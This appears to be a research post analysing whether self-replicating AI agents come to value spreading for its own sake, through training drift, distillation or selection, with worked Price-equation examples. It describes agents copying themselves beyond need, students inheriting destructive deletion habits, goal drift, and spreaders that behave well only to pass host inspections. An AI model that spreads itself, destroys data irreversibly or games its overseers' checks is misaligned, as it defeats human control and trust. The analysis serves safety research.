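The danger is greater if the agent stores the conclusion instead of repeating the reasoning. Carlsmith notes that once a model has stored the conclusion that it should do well in training, further training might fix that conclusion in place and remove the goal that led to it. In the same way, the archive agent could store the conclusion that it should make copies and lose its concern for the archive. Storing conclusions saves time, so developers who push an agent to work faster may make this more likely.

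Cases in which copying harms the goal would give training a positive reason to keep the check. Suppose that such cases make up a fraction *f* of training, that a harmful copy loses *L* in reward, and that checking costs *c* in every case. Then checking pays if

*f* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the check reduces the reward by 0.1 percent, in line with Carlsmith's estimate of the computation, and a harmful copy loses all of it. Checking then increases the average reward as long as copying is the wrong choice in more than one case in a thousand. The archive agent would probably meet such cases without anyone arranging them, because its fifth copy saves only three minutes of outage a year. An agent that developers train only on emergencies might not meet them.

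The argument from disuse can also count against the prediction that agents will become terminal spreaders. In a footnote, Redwood Research points out that a system seeking influence for its own sake has unused tendencies too, such as a readiness to gain influence by means other than doing well in training. These might waste away too. If the archive agent's usual way of copying always works, it never has to look for another, so it could lose the readiness to do so, which is what distinguishes a terminal spreader from an agent with a habit. Disuse alone would therefore tend to produce an agent like the overtrained rats, which kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. To produce a terminal spreader, training would probably also have to put obstacles in the way of copying and reward the agent for getting round them.

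### Training on the agent's own records

Developers can train an agent's successor on records of the agent's work. The successor starts with the agent's weights, and so with the condition, but training on the records may or may not preserve that condition.

Whether a successor learns to copy only when copying helps depends on which situations the training records contain. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) makes the general point that training on stored records can cover only the situations that arose while the teacher was working. If copying always helped, the records contain no example of the agent holding back. If the agent sometimes held back, the developers might discard those records because nothing happened in them. The successor would then see no sign in training that the agent copied only when it helped.

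Keeping the agent's written reasoning in the training records may not preserve its reason for copying. Suppose every record of copying begins with a note that a server has failed and the archive needs another copy. A successor trained on these records will learn to write that note before it copies, but it may do so only because the note always comes first, without having checked any server. To find out, one would have to give it a case in which every server was working and see whether it wrote the note anyway.

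Records of an agent's own work readily pass on its behaviour, but they help preserve the reason for that behaviour only if they include cases where the reason affected what the agent did.

### Training on another model's outputs

A student trained on a different model's outputs may never have had the condition, but it can still pick up the teacher's way of working. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared 284 records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixing software with 498 records from a smaller model trained on Sonnet's work. The smaller model had learned every type of action that Sonnet used, and relied more heavily on a few of them.

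Restraint, such as ignoring a misleading cue, seems harder to pass on. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) studied teacher models that had learned to ignore such cues. An image classifier relies on one if, for instance, it recognises cows by the grass around them. The paper tested eight methods of removing this reliance, using five model sizes and four datasets. Ordinary distillation often failed to pass on the improvement, and many students relied on misleading cues more than their teachers did. Starting the student from the teacher's weights helped, as did adding more varied training data. The parallel with spreading is loose, but the results show that a student can learn a teacher's answers without learning to ignore what the teacher ignores.

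Students can also acquire tendencies that don't appear in their training data. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher on 150 tasks that called for deleting something, such as a spammer's account. The teacher then carried out harmless tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. The researchers threw out every record that mentioned deletion and trained a student on the rest. They then gave the student ambiguous tasks where it could delete something or take a milder action, such as archiving it.

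The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5 percent of trials, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model. Its rate ranged from 9 to 60 percent across three training runs. Some of the increase seems to have come from the distillation process itself, since a control student whose teacher had learned to use reversible actions also became more destructive. When the agents could investigate before acting, the control student's increase disappeared, but 33.9 percent of attempts by the deletion-trained teacher's student still ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 6.4 percent for the original model.

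This is probably the closest experimental parallel to conversion by retraining. The lineage trained first on tasks that always called for deletion and then on tasks that never did, so neither round required it to decide whether deletion was appropriate. It then deleted things much more often when it had a choice. However, the teacher may have lost its restraint before the student learned from it, and a bias towards deleting is not the same as valuing deletion. *Imprinting* (2026) similarly found that students learning a task also picked up some of their teacher's readiness or reluctance to accept harm, though the effect was weaker with one family of teachers. This happened even when the students wrote the text themselves and the teachers only scored it.

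The best-known work of this kind is Cloud and colleagues' study of subliminal learning. The researchers instructed a teacher model to prefer cats, had it generate number sequences, and discarded any output that contained anything else. Some student models trained on these sequences came to prefer cats too, though they never saw the instruction. The preference did not transfer when the teacher and student had started from independently chosen weights.

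Cloud and colleagues propose that the change in weights that makes the teacher express a love of cats also slightly alters the numbers it produces. When a student with the same starting weights learns to reproduce those numbers, training tends to push its weights in the same direction. An unrelated model might learn to produce the same numbers through a quite different change in its weights, with no effect on what it says about cats.

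Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the effect is not strictly limited to related models. They used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table's middle column gives the share of students whose preference was stronger than any control's, and the last column the typical size of the effect among those students.

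| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between less closely related models therefore occurred but was usually weak. This limit gives little protection within a lineage, because its members often share their starting weights. It matters more when an agent spreads by winning over unrelated models.

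*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that the effect disappeared when training updated all of a model's weights, although Tang and colleagues still found it in a small Pythia model. The first paper also found that the effect depended heavily on context. One student, whose teacher loved wolves, mentioned them in about 50 percent of its answers when the conversation opened with the same standard instruction as in training, but in 13 percent when it opened with no instruction. A preference that depends this much on the opening instruction looks more like a triggered response than a settled goal.

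Subliminal learning can pass on more than visible behaviour. A student might pick up an archive agent's concern for its readers from outputs that never mention them. But the experiments transmitted simple preferences, and a condition such as "copy only if it helps the archive" is more complicated. A liking for copying could get through without the condition, though no experiment described above tried to transmit the two together.

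### Notes and prompts

Only written instructions can pass on the reason word for word. The successor runs on the same weights as its predecessor, so it can still understand why the archive needed copies and when to stop making them. However, a summary can drop the reason and leave the successor with a conclusion and nothing to check it against. Carlsmith observes that saving a conclusion in an external memory starts to look much like saving it in the model's weights. But a person can read a note and restore the missing reason, which is much harder to do with weights.

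Even if the reason stays in the prompt, the agent may not act on it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents return to their main goal after pursuing a subgoal for a long time. They regarded failure to return as a possible early sign of intrinsification, or conversion.

In their simulation, an AI model manages an investment fund, and its main goal is to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owns. The researchers prompt it to pursue profit first, as a step towards that goal, until it meets a set target such as a certain fund size. It must then detect that it has met the target, invest in low-emission companies and sell its shares in high-emission ones. The profit phase lasted up to 64 simulated quarters, and the researchers then observed the model for ten more.

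All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, and even after 64 quarters it only occasionally failed to sell old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. The models were generally worse at selling shares they already held than at choosing new ones. In a harder version, news stories and emails also urged the agent to keep pursuing profit. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini at the end of these runs what its goal was, it usually gave one close to the subgoal.

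Further tests suggest that the models were mostly continuing a pattern rather than treating a means as an end. The researchers replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token (a small chunk of text), and drift fell sharply, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. They then filled the agent's earlier replies with random strings, and the models drifted more as the number of these replies grew. Repeating nonsense because it fills the earlier replies does not mean that the agent has come to value it. Arike and colleagues treat this evidence as suggestive because most of the correlations between the two kinds of drift were not statistically significant.

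In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, this time with low emissions as the subgoal and profit as the main goal. When the newer models ran the task from the start, they always recognised when to switch to the main goal, and most drifted little. In another version, GPT-4o mini ran the subgoal phase and ten further quarters, and then a newer model took over with the full record and the original instructions. When the subgoal phase lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the main goal within ten quarters.

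The other models mostly identified the right goal and put new money into profitable shares, but they kept the low-emission shares they had inherited. An archive agent that behaved the same way would stop making copies once the national library took over, but leave all the surplus ones running.

Most of the models did recover fully when Menon and colleagues ran a similar hand-off in a simulated emergency room. Clear wording sometimes helped too. After a different kind of hand-off, for example, GPT-5-mini returned fully to the main goal only if the prompt explicitly required the agent to reinvest its existing holdings. In another test, the researchers left the same model in charge but changed the goal in its original instructions after 15 quarters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal when it answered directly, but usually switched to the new one when it could reason at length first.

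In all these simulations the weights stayed fixed, so starting a fresh conversation would have removed the drift. The drift could persist through a lineage only if each agent passed its record to the next, or if developers trained a successor on those records. None of the goal drift or subliminal learning experiments involved spreading. To test this directly, researchers could give an agent copying as a subgoal for a long time, then see whether it deletes its surplus copies when the main goal requires it.

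## When selection favours spreading for its own sake

Unlike conversion, replacement happens only if terminal spreaders leave more successors than instrumental spreaders do, and often they won't. Suppose half the agents looking after an archive want it to stay available, and the other half only want more copies of themselves. While servers keep failing and every copy helps keep the archive available, both halves copy themselves whenever they can. They leave the same number of successors, so the population stays evenly split.

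The main difficulty for any argument that selection produces terminal spreaders (agents that value spreading for its own sake) is that selection acts on what agents do, and motives matter only through behaviour. Terminal spreaders can therefore become more common relative to instrumental spreaders (agents that spread as a means to something else) only if they behave differently and the difference brings them more successors.

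In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) predicted how civilisations that spread between the stars would behave, even though nobody knows what they would want. He argued that if nothing travels faster than light, selection may eventually determine how the colonists at the frontier behave. This let him predict where they would settle, how long they would stay and how many "seeds" they would launch, with only weak assumptions about their technology. But we couldn't infer the colonists' motives from their behaviour. Colonists who behaved exactly as Hanson predicted might love expansion, or might want the territory for something else.

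### Three kinds of motive that can do equally well

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* works through this problem for AI training. Its example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for high scores from a second model that grades its work. Training strengthens whatever patterns inside the agent led to rewarded actions. To predict which motives will gain influence, the essay diagrams the chain of causes from the agent's actions, through reward, to a pattern's influence on later behaviour and the effects of that influence. A motive tends to gain influence if pursuing its aim also causes the motive to be selected.

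Three kinds of motive can be equally fit. "Fitness-seekers" want to be selected, or want something that leads almost directly to selection, such as reward. "Schemers" want something that being selected would help them achieve, such as a world with more paperclips years from now. "Kludges" are bundles of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one setting and flattering the user in another, that together happen to produce the best-scoring behaviour.

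A terminal spreader is much like a fitness-seeker. An agent that copies itself for the sake of the archive has the structure of a schemer, though the definition of a schemer doesn't require deception. A kludge with no overall aim might copy itself when a server fails, when readers complain of delays and when an administrator asks. If only these situations arise, all three kinds of agent could leave the same number of successors.

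According to the essay, kludges should do worse in unfamiliar situations, because an agent with a separate rule for each familiar case has no rule for a new one, while an agent with a general aim can work out what to do. A varied environment should therefore favour general aims over bundles of habits, but it gives no advantage to wanting copies over wanting the archive.

An agent that values copies of itself may not leave the most successors. The essay contrasts an agent that wants reward with one that wants influence over its later behaviour. Suppose developers honestly offer a high reward for doing something harmful, then retrain any model that accepts. The agent that wants reward accepts and loses its influence, while the one that wants influence declines. Similarly, a terminal spreader that cares how many copies exist tonight might flood a network and lose them all when the administrators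 arrive in the morning. One that cares how many exist in ten years would show more restraint. Over many generations, selection should favour the more patient spreader, which is also harder to tell apart from an agent that cares about the archive.

### Where their behaviour differs

Most obviously, an agent that pursues its original goal has fewer resources left for copying itself. If maintaining the archive takes 5 percent of each server's capacity, an agent that maintains it might make 1.9 copies per generation, while one that spreads for its own sake could make 2.0.

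A much larger difference appears once the agent has enough copies. An agent that cares about the archive then only replaces the copies it loses, so it leaves about one successor per generation, while a terminal spreader may still be doubling. It might leave none if it finds a better way to achieve its goal. For example, an agent that cared only about readers would hand its servers over to a better archiving program, which a terminal spreader would not do.

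Spreading can also harm the original goal, for instance when copies crowd the archive's files off a disk. Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) lists related handicaps: some agents refuse to lie or steal, avoid strategies that cause suffering, have something fragile to protect, or spend effort making sure their successors share their values. But a terminal spreader may have some of these handicaps too. It could want as many copies as possible and still refuse to steal a server. It also has its own reason not to crowd out files if administrators ban agents that do.

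The last difference is the time an agent spends working out whether a copy would serve its goal. If this takes only 0.1 percent of the agent's computation, skipping it saves little. The saving is also greater for an agent that copies itself by habit at every restart than for a terminal spreader, which still has to work out how to get more copies.

How much of an advantage terminal spreaders have therefore depends heavily on the original goal. The advantage is large over agents with a modest goal that a few copies can satisfy, and perhaps very small over agents whose goal always requires more copies.

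### Growing first and pursuing the goal later

An agent with a sufficiently ambitious goal might remove even the small advantage by putting everything into growth at first. In his talk, Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he credits to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness can compete with a paperclip-maker by doing everything the paperclip-maker does until the end, when they decide how to use the resources they have gathered.

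Suppose an agent wants to preserve all human writing for a million years. It can neglect today's readers while it grows. If it starts as a single copy and doubles every generation, there will be more than a trillion copies after forty generations. Carrying the goal in the meantime is almost no burden, because a hundred bytes of instructions take up only one part in ten billion of a one-terabyte agent.

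Limits on growth also restrict how far a small advantage can compound. Suppose systems that value spreading for its own sake start as 1 percent of the population and leave 2.0 successors each, while the others leave 1.9. After forty generations they would still make up about 7 percent, and by then the population would have filled any plausible supply of servers.

Carlsmith doubts that the assumption always holds, citing "locust-like" agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 percent sooner. The paperclip-maker could copy this strategy, but it would have less and less left to make into paperclips. Two agents that both wanted to use the galaxies for something could agree not to burn them, but locusts would gain nothing from the agreement. It is unclear whether space offers such a trade-off,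 and Carlsmith says this depends on physics outside his expertise.

The archive has a more ordinary version of the same problem, because an agent can put off serving readers but can't restore the only surviving copy of a book after deleting it. So it has to carry the books as well as the goal, and the books may take up a lot of space. Postponing the goal also fails when the goal has a deadline. A librarian who wants readers to have access this year isn't helped by an agent that plans to begin after forty generations.

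Even a patient agent must keep using resources for defence when it finally stops growing and turns to its archive, because any remaining terminal spreaders will still want its servers. It must also keep its original goal through a long period in which that goal affects no decisions. If developers retrain the agent during that period, disuse of the goal might turn spreading from a means into an end. Growing first protects against replacement, but it increases the risk of this conversion unless each copy is exact.

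*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* makes the broader claim that some values help more with expansion than others and that, all else equal, the civilisations that expand fastest should be more likely to have them. This is plausible, but these values needn't include expansion itself. A patient civilisation with few scruples that wanted endless paperclips would expand very effectively. Selection for goals that cause spreading could therefore fill a population with agents that have ambitious goals and spread only as a means to achieve them.

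### Which motive is likelier to arise

When two motives produce the same behaviour, how common each one is depends on how readily training produces it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares this to updating a probability on evidence. A motive's success under selection changes its odds, but the starting odds still matter.

One argument about the starting odds is based on the number of possible goals. Indefinitely many goals can give an agent reason to spread, such as preserving an archive, making paperclips, curing a disease or running a business, but very few amount to valuing spreading itself. If training picked at random from all the motives that produce the same copying behaviour, it would almost always pick an instrumental one. The essay uses this argument to give schemers higher starting odds than fitness-seekers.

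A commenter on the essay objected that such counts prove nothing without an account of what neural networks tend to learn. That seems right. Infinitely many wavy curves pass through three points on a straight line, but anyone who joins the points with a ruler gets the line. The count also depends on how finely goals are divided, since wanting copies of one's weights, instructions or name could count as one goal or three.

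The opposing argument is that valuing copies directly is simpler. Redwood Research notes that fitness-seekers and schemers are both simple in that each has a single goal that applies everywhere. Schemers, however, also need to reason from their goal to the value of being selected. "Keep the archive available" might be as short a goal as "make more copies", but the weights needed to get from the archive to copying are probably more complicated overall. How much the extra reasoning matters therefore depends on whether only the goal has to be simple or all the weights do.

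The two arguments can cancel out. Suppose it takes *n* extra bits to specify what the copies are for, and each extra bit makes a motive half as likely to arise. Then there are at most 2ⁿ such purposes, each 1/2ⁿ as likely as valuing copies for their own sake. With ten bits, there are 1,024 possible purposes, each 1/1,024 as likely, so together they are about as likely as the terminal motive. Adding up purposes of different lengths favours instrumental spreading, while a steeper penalty for complexity favours terminal spreading. Nobody knows how steep the penalty is in real training, so neither argument settles which motive is more likely.

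The archive agent's lineage begins with a concern for the archive. Later training may alter that concern, but it doesn't pick a new motive from scratch each generation. Many possible changes would replace the archive with another purpose that copying serves, and only a few would make copying itself the purpose. This difference in number gives some reason to expect a lineage to lose its original goal without coming to value spreading for its own sake.

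### Measuring selection and conversion separately

An equation that the population geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s shows how much each route contributes. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it for a population that contains several kinds of individual. For each kind *i*:

- *x*ᵢ is its share of the present population.
- *f*ᵢ is its fitness, the average number of successors each member leaves.
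- *z*ᵢ is the value of whatever trait is of interest. Here it is 1 for terminal spreaders and 0 for everyone else.
- *z*′ᵢ is the average value of that trait among its successors.
- *s*ᵢ is the share of the next generation that descends from it, which equals *x*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ / *f̄*, where *f̄* is the average fitness of the whole population.

Because *z* is 1 for terminal spreaders and 0 for the rest, its average, *z̄*, is simply their share of the population. That average is the sum of *x*ᵢ × *z*ᵢ now and the sum of *s*ᵢ × *z*′ᵢ in the next generation. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

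change in *z̄* = Σ (*s*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ) × *z*ᵢ + Σ *s*ᵢ × (*z*′ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)

where Σ means the sum over all kinds. The sum before the plus sign equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, a measure of how far the two go together. So the Price equation is usually written

change in *z̄* = Cov(*f* / *f̄*, *z*) + Σ *s*ᵢ × (*z*′ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)

The covariance, or selection term, measures replacement. It is positive when terminal spreaders leave more successors than average, and zero when everyone leaves the same number. The remaining sum, the transmission term (Harris calls it the mutation term), measures conversion. It is zero if every successor has the same motive as its parent.

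The equation holds for any population because it follows from the definitions. Using it to make predictions requires values for the fitnesses and the rate of conversion.

Suppose, then, that terminal spreaders start as 1 percent of the archive agents and leave 2.0 copies per generation, while agents that maintain the archive leave 1.9. With selection alone, the ratio of terminal spreaders to the rest grows by a factor of 2.0/1.9 each generation. It starts at 1 to 99, so terminal spreaders make up half the population after

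ln 99 / ln(2.0/1.9) ≈ 90 generations

Suppose instead that everyone leaves the same number of copies, but 1 percent of the archive-keepers' successors become terminal spreaders each generation. The share that still keeps the archive after *t* generations is 0.99 × 0.99ᵗ, which falls to half after about 68 generations. If selection and conversion both operate, the share falls to half after about 32.

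Selection and conversion together work so quickly because conversion adds terminal spreaders while there are too few for selection to have much effect, and selection adds more as they become common. In the first generation, conversion raises their share of the population by 0.99 percentage points and selection raises it by only 0.05. Selection becomes the larger contributor once their share exceeds 19 percent, after about fourteen generations. By the time they make up half the population, selection is adding 1.3 points a generation and conversion only 0.5.

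The original 1 percent of terminal spreaders hardly matters when selection and conversion both operate. If the population started with none, selection alone could never produce one, but selection and conversion together would bring them to half the population only about one generation later than if it had started with 1 percent. A slow, steady rate of conversion can therefore matter more than a single rare mutant.

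The size of the advantage matters a great deal. In the next table, there is no conversion, and terminal spreaders start at 1 percent and leave 2.0 copies.

| Copies left by archive-keepers | What might cause the difference | Generations until terminal spreaders are half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.998 | Time spent checking whether a copy helps | About 4,600 |
| 1.98 | An archive that uses 1 percent of capacity | About 457 |
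| 1.9 | An archive that uses 5 percent of capacity | About 90 |
| 1.0 | The archive already has enough copies | About 7 |

These figures assume that terminal spreaders never change back. If 1 percent of their successors returned to keeping the archive each generation, conversion alone would never raise terminal spreaders' share above half. With the advantage of 2.0 to 1.9 as well, their share would settle at about 84 percent.

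Accurate copying can also outweigh fast copying. Harris describes "survival of the flattest", a biological effect that experiments with viruses have confirmed. A type that reproduces quickly but has many defective offspring can lose to a slower type whose offspring remain viable when they mutate. Similarly, suppose a terminal spreader leaves 2.0 successors, but copying errors make one in ten revert to keeping the archive. It leaves only 1.8 terminal spreaders, while an archive-keeper that copies itself accurately leaves 1.9 archive-keepers.

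### When hosts keep only useful copies

So far the archive has been a burden on agents that maintain it. But the servers' owners may delete any copy that doesn't serve the archive. In Harris's account, too, humans control the computing resources that AI systems get for their successors.

Reverse the numbers, so that archive-keepers leave 2.0 copies and terminal spreaders 1.9. With selection alone, terminal spreaders become rarer, and their share halves roughly every fourteen generations. But if 1 percent of archive-keepers' successors still convert each generation, terminal spreaders don't disappear. Their share settles where the number that selection removes equals the number that conversion adds:

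long-run share = *u* × *f*ₐ / (*f*ₐ − *f*ₜ)

Here *u* is the rate of conversion, *f*ₐ the fitness of archive-keepers and *f*ₜ the fitness of terminal spreaders. With these numbers the share is 0.01 × 2.0 / 0.1, or 20 percent, even though the hosts favour archive-keepers. If stricter hosts cut terminal spreaders to 1.0 copies, the share would be 2 percent. If laxer hosts let them leave 1.99, the formula would give more than 1, which means that terminal spreaders would eventually take over despite leaving fewer copies than archive-keepers.

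A more serious problem is that hosts, too, can judge only behaviour. A terminal spreader that understands the rule will look after the archive in order to be kept. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes a similar point about developers who inspect a model before releasing it. A model that wants to be released has good reason to pass the inspection, whereas one that wants only immediate reward may reveal its motive.

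If all the terminal spreaders behaved like this, both kinds would leave the same number of copies, and the hosts' rule would have no effect on their shares of the population. Conversion alone would then bring terminal spreaders to half the population in 68 generations. The archive would still be in good order, so readers would notice nothing, but half the agents would be maintaining it as a means of getting copied. If the hosts later stopped checking, those agents would have no reason to maintain it.

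Selection by hosts can therefore protect the archive for as long as the checks continue, without protecting the motive. To protect the motive too, hosts would have to test agents in situations where the two kinds of spreader would act differently, for example by offering them servers that were no use to the archive. This works only if the agents don't realise they are being tested.

### Does selection erase the difference between means and ends?

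Some writers think that selection will eventually make the distinction between instrumental and terminal values meaningless. They are arguing against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form, which holds only that such agents can exist, from a strong form, which adds that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than the goal itself requires. It supports the strong form by imagining aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake shouldn't either.

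*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* argues that such a goal wouldn't last. An AI system that stopped making useless paperclips would have more resources for surviving, and would in time displace those that kept making them. The essay compares giving an AI system an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point, because a small disturbance will eventually knock it over and it won't right itself.

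Freestone goes further and argues that self-perpetuation comes before every other goal. An AI system can't manage someone's diary after it has ceased to exist, so its other goals will last only if they help it to continue. But something can be necessary for every goal without being a goal itself. A composer has to eat in order to write symphonies, and may still care more about the symphonies than about food. Survival may also depend on the other goals, since a diary manager might continue to exist precisely because its owner wants the diary managed.

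The fullest version is a forum essay from April 2026, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. It argues that when agents compete and improve themselves over a long period, "what begin as means under selection harden into ends", and that the aim that wins is greater intelligence, because intelligence improves every other means. The essay accepts that an intelligent paperclip-maker is possible, and that a superintelligent agent needn't be kind to people.

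The essay mainly argues that a narrow goal is hard to keep. As a paperclip-maker learns more physics, it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip in its new picture of the world. It must go on wanting paperclips after discovering that it wants them only because of an accident of training. It must also turn down changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, while defending itself against rivals with no such commitment. The essay acknowledges the usual reply, that a paperclip-maker can pursue science and resources as means for as long as necessary. It answers that using the right means once isn't enough, because under selection a motive has to survive repeated changes in the agent and its surroundings.

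This is a reason to expect a disadvantage, but not an estimate of its size, which matters a great deal. With the archive figures, rivals would take half the population in 90 generations if the disadvantage were 5 percent, but in about 4,600 if it were 0.1 percent. The translation might also put an agent at little disadvantage if the agent postponed deciding exactly what counts as a paperclip until it was ready to make them.

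Some of the essay's other steps are weaker. Learning that a goal arose by accident doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to drop it. People who learn that evolution gave them their love for their children generally go on loving them. The strong orthogonality thesis, as Arbital states it, is about how difficult an agent would be to create, not which goals competition would favour, so it could be true even if paperclip-makers always lost in the end.

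The essay concedes that much depends on whether one agent could win early and then prevent further competition. Selection among rivals would stop, and the winner could keep whatever goal it happened to have. The essay replies that permanent control is very hard, because the winner would need intelligence to repair itself, supervise its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee. But the winner could always need intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. For example, an agent that wanted only paperclips might use its intelligence forever to protect them.

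The same objection applies to the idea that selection erases the distinction. Selection can't favour either instrumental or terminal spreaders unless agents meet situations in which the two would act differently. If they do, selection may favour terminal spreaders, but the distinction then affects which agents survive. In his talk, Carlsmith makes the more cautious claim that valuing useful things for their own sake may give an agent a competitive advantage, and that selection may therefore push in that direction. The cases above support this for goals that use up resources or are easily satisfied.

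*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* also only partly supports the idea that spreading becomes an end in itself. It predicts that a system that merely repeats itself will stop improving and lose to more capable rivals. On that view, a system that valued spreading for its own sake and filled every server with identical copies would win only temporarily. The essay lists evidence that would count against this view, such as self-modifying systems that keep arbitrary goals, or narrow agents that regularly beat agents aiming at intelligence.

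One commenter doubted that intelligence wins, because ants are enormously successful without being clever. The commenter argued that software could reproduce faster than ants and copy useful mechanisms from its competitors, so huge numbers of simple, varied agents might outcompete a few very intelligent ones. The reply was that ants aren't competing with people for control of the world, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. That may be true of ants, which evolve slowly, but the commenter's point was that software could evolve faster. If the commenter is right, the agents that spread most successfully might be too simple to value spreading, or anything else.

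## What natural selection made animals want

Natural selection has favoured replication in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so they are a good place to look for evidence that it produces a desire to replicate. In people, at least, it mostly hasn't. People want food, sex, status and company for their own sake. Many also want children and love the ones they have, but very few want as many as possible, and many choose to have fewer so that they can have more of other things. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, point to the demographic transition, in which incomes rose and fertility fell. Having fewer children and investing more in each might sometimes leave as many descendants, but Rayo and Robson take the transition as strong initial evidence that people give up descendants for other things.

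*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* uses the term "vicarious selectors" for tastes and feelings that select among an animal's behaviors before natural selection does. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids poison without knowing what poison is. A plainer word is "proxy", meaning something an animal values for its own sake because it usually led to offspring in its ancestors' lives.

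It is odd that animals need proxies at all. An animal that wanted only offspring could still eat, because eating would help it have them, just as the archive agent copies itself because copies help the archive. Economists have proposed several reasons why selection didn't produce such an animal, all concerning what an individual can know.

### A choice based on poor information

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, reduce the problem to one choice. An animal can accept an option, such as food that a rival is guarding, or reject it. It survives to reproduce with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. The animal can't observe these probabilities, but it gets a noisy signal of each and turns both signals into estimates by the same rule. Reproducing has a utility of 1, and failing to reproduce has a utility of 0. Eating can also have a utility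 of its own, *y*, whether or not the animal goes on to reproduce. To maximise its expected utility, the animal eats if

*y* + δ > 0

where δ is its estimate of *p* minus its estimate of *q*.

Animals differ in *y*, and selection favours the value of *y* that leads to reproduction most often. If an animal reads its signals correctly, that value is zero, because any pleasure in eating would sometimes make it eat when eating lowered its chance of reproducing. An animal that fully understands its world would therefore reproduce more often if it cared only about descendants than if it also cared about food or sex.

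Suppose instead that the animal underrates food. When it judges eating to be 10 percentage points worse than going without, the two are in fact equally good on average. A *y* of 0.1 corrects the mistake, because it makes the animal indifferent in exactly those cases. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best *y* always satisfies

E(*p* − *q* | δ = −*y*) = 0

where E( · | · ) is the average of the first quantity over the occasions when the second condition holds.

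In one of their examples, *q* is always 1/3, while *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The animal sees *p* exactly, but its estimate of *q* is a random number between 0 and 1. If it cares only about reproducing, it succeeds 50 percent of the time. The best *y* is 1/3, which raises its success rate to about 52.5 percent. An animal that knew both probabilities would succeed 55.6 percent of the time, so the taste for eating makes up a little under half of the loss from not knowing *q*. This 5 percent relative advantage is about the same as archive agents that leave 2.0 copies have over those that leave 1.9.

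How much an animal enjoys something therefore depends on its mistakes in close decisions, and may not reflect how much the thing matters for reproduction. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship. Samuelson and Swinkels also use the model to explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. Suppose crossing a snake-infested swamp kills one person in a thousand and the rest notice no danger, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills two in a thousand and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous, but people who eat one usually learn that it is poisonous and stop eating them. People who cross the swamp get no such warning, so an inherited fear of snakes is more useful to them.

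### Too few offspring to learn from

An animal could also try different options and count the offspring that result. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that this works badly because each individual has so few offspring. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B reverses these probabilities. An individual that tries each option once and commits to the one that produced more, tossing a coin if they tie, commits to the worse option one time in three, whereas an individual born preferring A always chooses correctly.

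In Robson's (2001) model, from *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, individuals choose repeatedly between two unfamiliar gambles that yield food, and the rate at which they eat determines their expected number of offspring. If they inherit a utility for food that matches this relationship, they can learn which gamble is better with a simple rule of thumb. Robson also shows that any rule that does as well with every possible gamble must behave as if it contained that utility function.

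Robson compares this to the chess program Deep Blue, which could examine every combination of moves only a short way ahead. It then scored the resulting positions by features such as the pieces each player had left. Having more pieces is a good guide to who will win when checkmate is too far off to calculate.

### Inherited tastes and local knowledge

Rayo and Robson ask how selection could best combine the experience of generations of ancestors with what one individual can see. If an individual knew both, its utility could depend only on its number of offspring. If its utility could adjust to every local detail, the individual could get 1 for the right action in each situation and 0 for any other, and would have nothing to work out. Rayo and Robson think neither is true of people. For instance, nobody is born knowing that a mate's immune system affects their children's health, but mates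 with compatible immune systems seem to smell good.

Their simplest example has an individual choose an amount *x*, which could be how much fat to eat. Its fitness is −(*x* − σ)², which is highest when *x* equals the ideal amount, σ. Its ancestors' experience points to an amount *s*, and its own observations point to an amount *t*. The best choice is the weighted average λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*, where λ is the share of the total precision that comes from the ancestors. An individual that knows only *t* will still make this choice if its utility is

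U = offspring − [λ / (1 − λ)] × (*x* − *s*)²

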